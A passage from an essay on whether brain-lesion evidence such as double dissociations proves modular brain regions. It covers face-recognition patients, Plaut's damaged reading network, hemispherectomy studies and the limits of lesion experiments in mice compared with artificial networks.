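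Brain damage can impair the recognition of faces and objects separately. After a series of strokes, a man known as W.J. could no longer recognize people's faces, but he took up sheep farming and learned to recognize his sheep by their faces. After a head injury, another man, C.K., could hardly recognize objects by sight but was normal at recognizing upright faces. When shown one of Arcimboldo's paintings of a head made of vegetables, he saw the face and not the vegetables. W.J.'s trouble with faces can't be explained simply by faces being harder to recognize than objects, because C.K. would then have had trouble with faces too.

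Stimulation provides a different kind of evidence. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed current through two face-selective spots in the brain of a man awaiting epilepsy surgery. He said the doctor's face had turned into someone else's. Other objects changed little, and he noticed nothing when the researchers only pretended to stimulate him. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported that stimulating face-selective spots in another patient made him see parts of a face on a box and on a ball. If the spots merely helped to distinguish similar objects of any kind, that would not explain why he saw a face on a box. But these experiments show only what activity in a spot can cause, and finding out whether the spot is needed requires seeing what happens when its function is lost.

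### Opposite patients from one network

David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) showed that a double dissociation in reading can arise in a system with no module for either ability. Patient PW could read many concrete words but few abstract ones, while patient CAV was better at abstract words. An obvious explanation is that the brain has a separate part for each kind of word.

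Plaut examined a network that he and Shallice had trained in 1993 to read 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract ones, such as "tact". The network converted letters into a meaning and the meaning into sounds. Each meaning was a set of features, such as "soft" or "found on farms". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words had 4.7. A direct route led from the letters to the features. A loop from the features through ten "clean-up" units and back then turned a roughly correct meaning into the exact one.

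Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random from one place at a time, 50 times for each amount of damage. The table compares two of their results with the patients' results.

| Reader | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network missing 20% of the first connections in the direct route | 53% | 25% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network missing 70% of the connections into the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

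Concrete words have many features, so they engage the loop strongly, and it can correct errors caused by damage to the direct route. Abstract words get little help from the loop, so damage to the direct route impairs their processing more than that of concrete words, and damage to the loop impairs it less. Both routes process every word, whether concrete or abstract.

Recordings would not have corrected the mistake. The clean-up units were mostly close to fully on or fully off for concrete words, but stayed near the middle for abstract ones. A neuroscientist who recorded this pattern, and then found that damaging the units impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, would have had two pieces of evidence for the wrong conclusion that the units were a concrete-word module.

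In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria replies that the direct route and the loop contribute differently, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them modules. That seems right, since the parts of Plaut's network specialize in steps in reading rather than kinds of word. Bullinaria also found that damage to large, fully distributed networks usually produces a dissociation in only one direction. Producing dissociations in both directions required carefully balancing how common words were against how regular they were.

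### Ruling out luck and wrong labels

Some double dissociations could arise by chance. Removing the same number of connections won't do exactly the same harm each time, and *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparently opposite deficits can be the two ends of a single bell curve. Malharin and colleagues found something like this when they damaged 100 copies of a simpler reading network. Random damage to the connections between letters and meanings left most simulated patients worse at abstract words but a few worse at concrete ones. If neurologists publish only the striking cases, a textbook could easily present one patient of each kind as evidence for two modules.

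Repeated cases are a good answer to this. If damage to an area were equally likely to leave a patient worse with faces than with objects or the reverse, the chance that ten patients with damage there would all be worse with faces would be about 1 in 1,000 (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024). This calculation holds only if researchers choose the patients by where the damage is, before they know what each has lost. Davies similarly argues that a double dissociation supports the best available explanation without proving it, and that knowing where the lesions are can strengthen the case.

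However, a finding can be repeated and still be wrongly labelled. In Plaut's network, the location of the damage was quite reliably associated with the kind of word lost. The remedy is to separately test descriptions that usually apply together, for example by training the network on abstract words with many features. W.J.'s recognition of sheep is a similar test for faces. If he had lost the ability to tell very similar things apart, he should have had trouble with sheep too.

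A double dissociation also cannot show whether a face area has a border or is the peak of a smooth map. Bullinaria gives the example of the visual cortex, where damage in one place blinds a person to the upper left of a scene and damage in another blinds a person to the lower right. Two such patients show a perfect double dissociation, even though the map between the damaged places is continuous.

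### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere in a child with severe epilepsy. Many of these children go on to speak, read and attend school, even when they have lost the left hemisphere, which most adults depend on for language. They usually have lasting weakness on one side of the body and lose half their field of vision.

In 2022 Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues tested people who had had this surgery in childhood. Recognizing words normally depends more on the left hemisphere, and recognizing faces more on the right. Yet the patients averaged above 80% on tests of both, whichever hemisphere remained. They were still less accurate than people with two hemispheres, perhaps because word and face recognition had to compete for less space.

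This is strong evidence that these abilities can be located outside their usual place in the brain. It is much weaker evidence against specialized tissue, because the remaining hemisphere may develop its own separate areas for words and faces. In a 2019 study, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned the brains of six adults with one hemisphere and found the usual networks of regions that are active together at rest. Links within each network were about as strong as normal, but links between networks were stronger. The networks were still distinct, though the divisions between them may have been less sharp.

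Age seems to matter a great deal. S.A., one of the two people in Kean and colleagues' study, fell ill at 45 and still understood sentences no better than chance at 78. A region that a small child can do without can therefore be necessary in an adult. The surgical cases may exaggerate how flexible a child's brain is, because years of seizures or an injury before birth may have moved some abilities to the other hemisphere before the operation.

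### The experiment that brains don't yet allow

An artificial network has none of these complications. Researchers can remove any part, test the network on every task, then restore the part exactly. Han and colleagues did much of this with 46 tasks, while mouse experiments typically use one to three. With so few tasks, a part can look specific to one task when it isn't, as happened with the "Donkey Kong transistors".

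To match this in a brain, researchers would train the same animals on dozens of tasks and silence every region on both sides, first alone and then in combination. Pinto and colleagues needed about 9,400 laser trials to test 29 pairs of patches on the tower task. There are 406 ways to combine two of those pairs, so testing every combination as thoroughly would take about 128,000 trials for that task alone. A mouse may need weeks to learn one task, and learning new ones may change how its brain performs the old ones. Light from outside the skull doesn't reach deep structures. Silencing a region also immediately changes activity in the regions it connects to, whereas in an artificial network researchers can hold everything else fixed.

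Silencing regions would also fail to reveal parts that are patterns of activity across neurons they share. Laboratories can now use shaped beams of light to control chosen neurons individually, but only in small volumes of tissue, mostly near the brain's surface. In people, surgeons stimulate only where a patient's treatment calls for it.

A smaller experiment that is already possible could explain why all 29 patches mattered in the harder mazes. Mice would learn four tasks, two with visual signals and two with touch signals. They would respond immediately in one task of each pair and after a delay in the other. The researchers would make the signals in the immediate tasks faint enough that all four tasks were equally difficult.

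| If a patch is needed for | Sight, immediate | Sight, delayed | Touch, immediate | Touch, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Worse | Worse | Same | Same |
| Memory | Same | Worse | Same | Worse |
| Anything difficult | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

If silencing most patches produced the result in the last row, that would suggest either that the cortex is much as Lashley described it or that silencing distracts the animals. Using weaker light or silencing a patch only during the delay could help distinguish these explanations.
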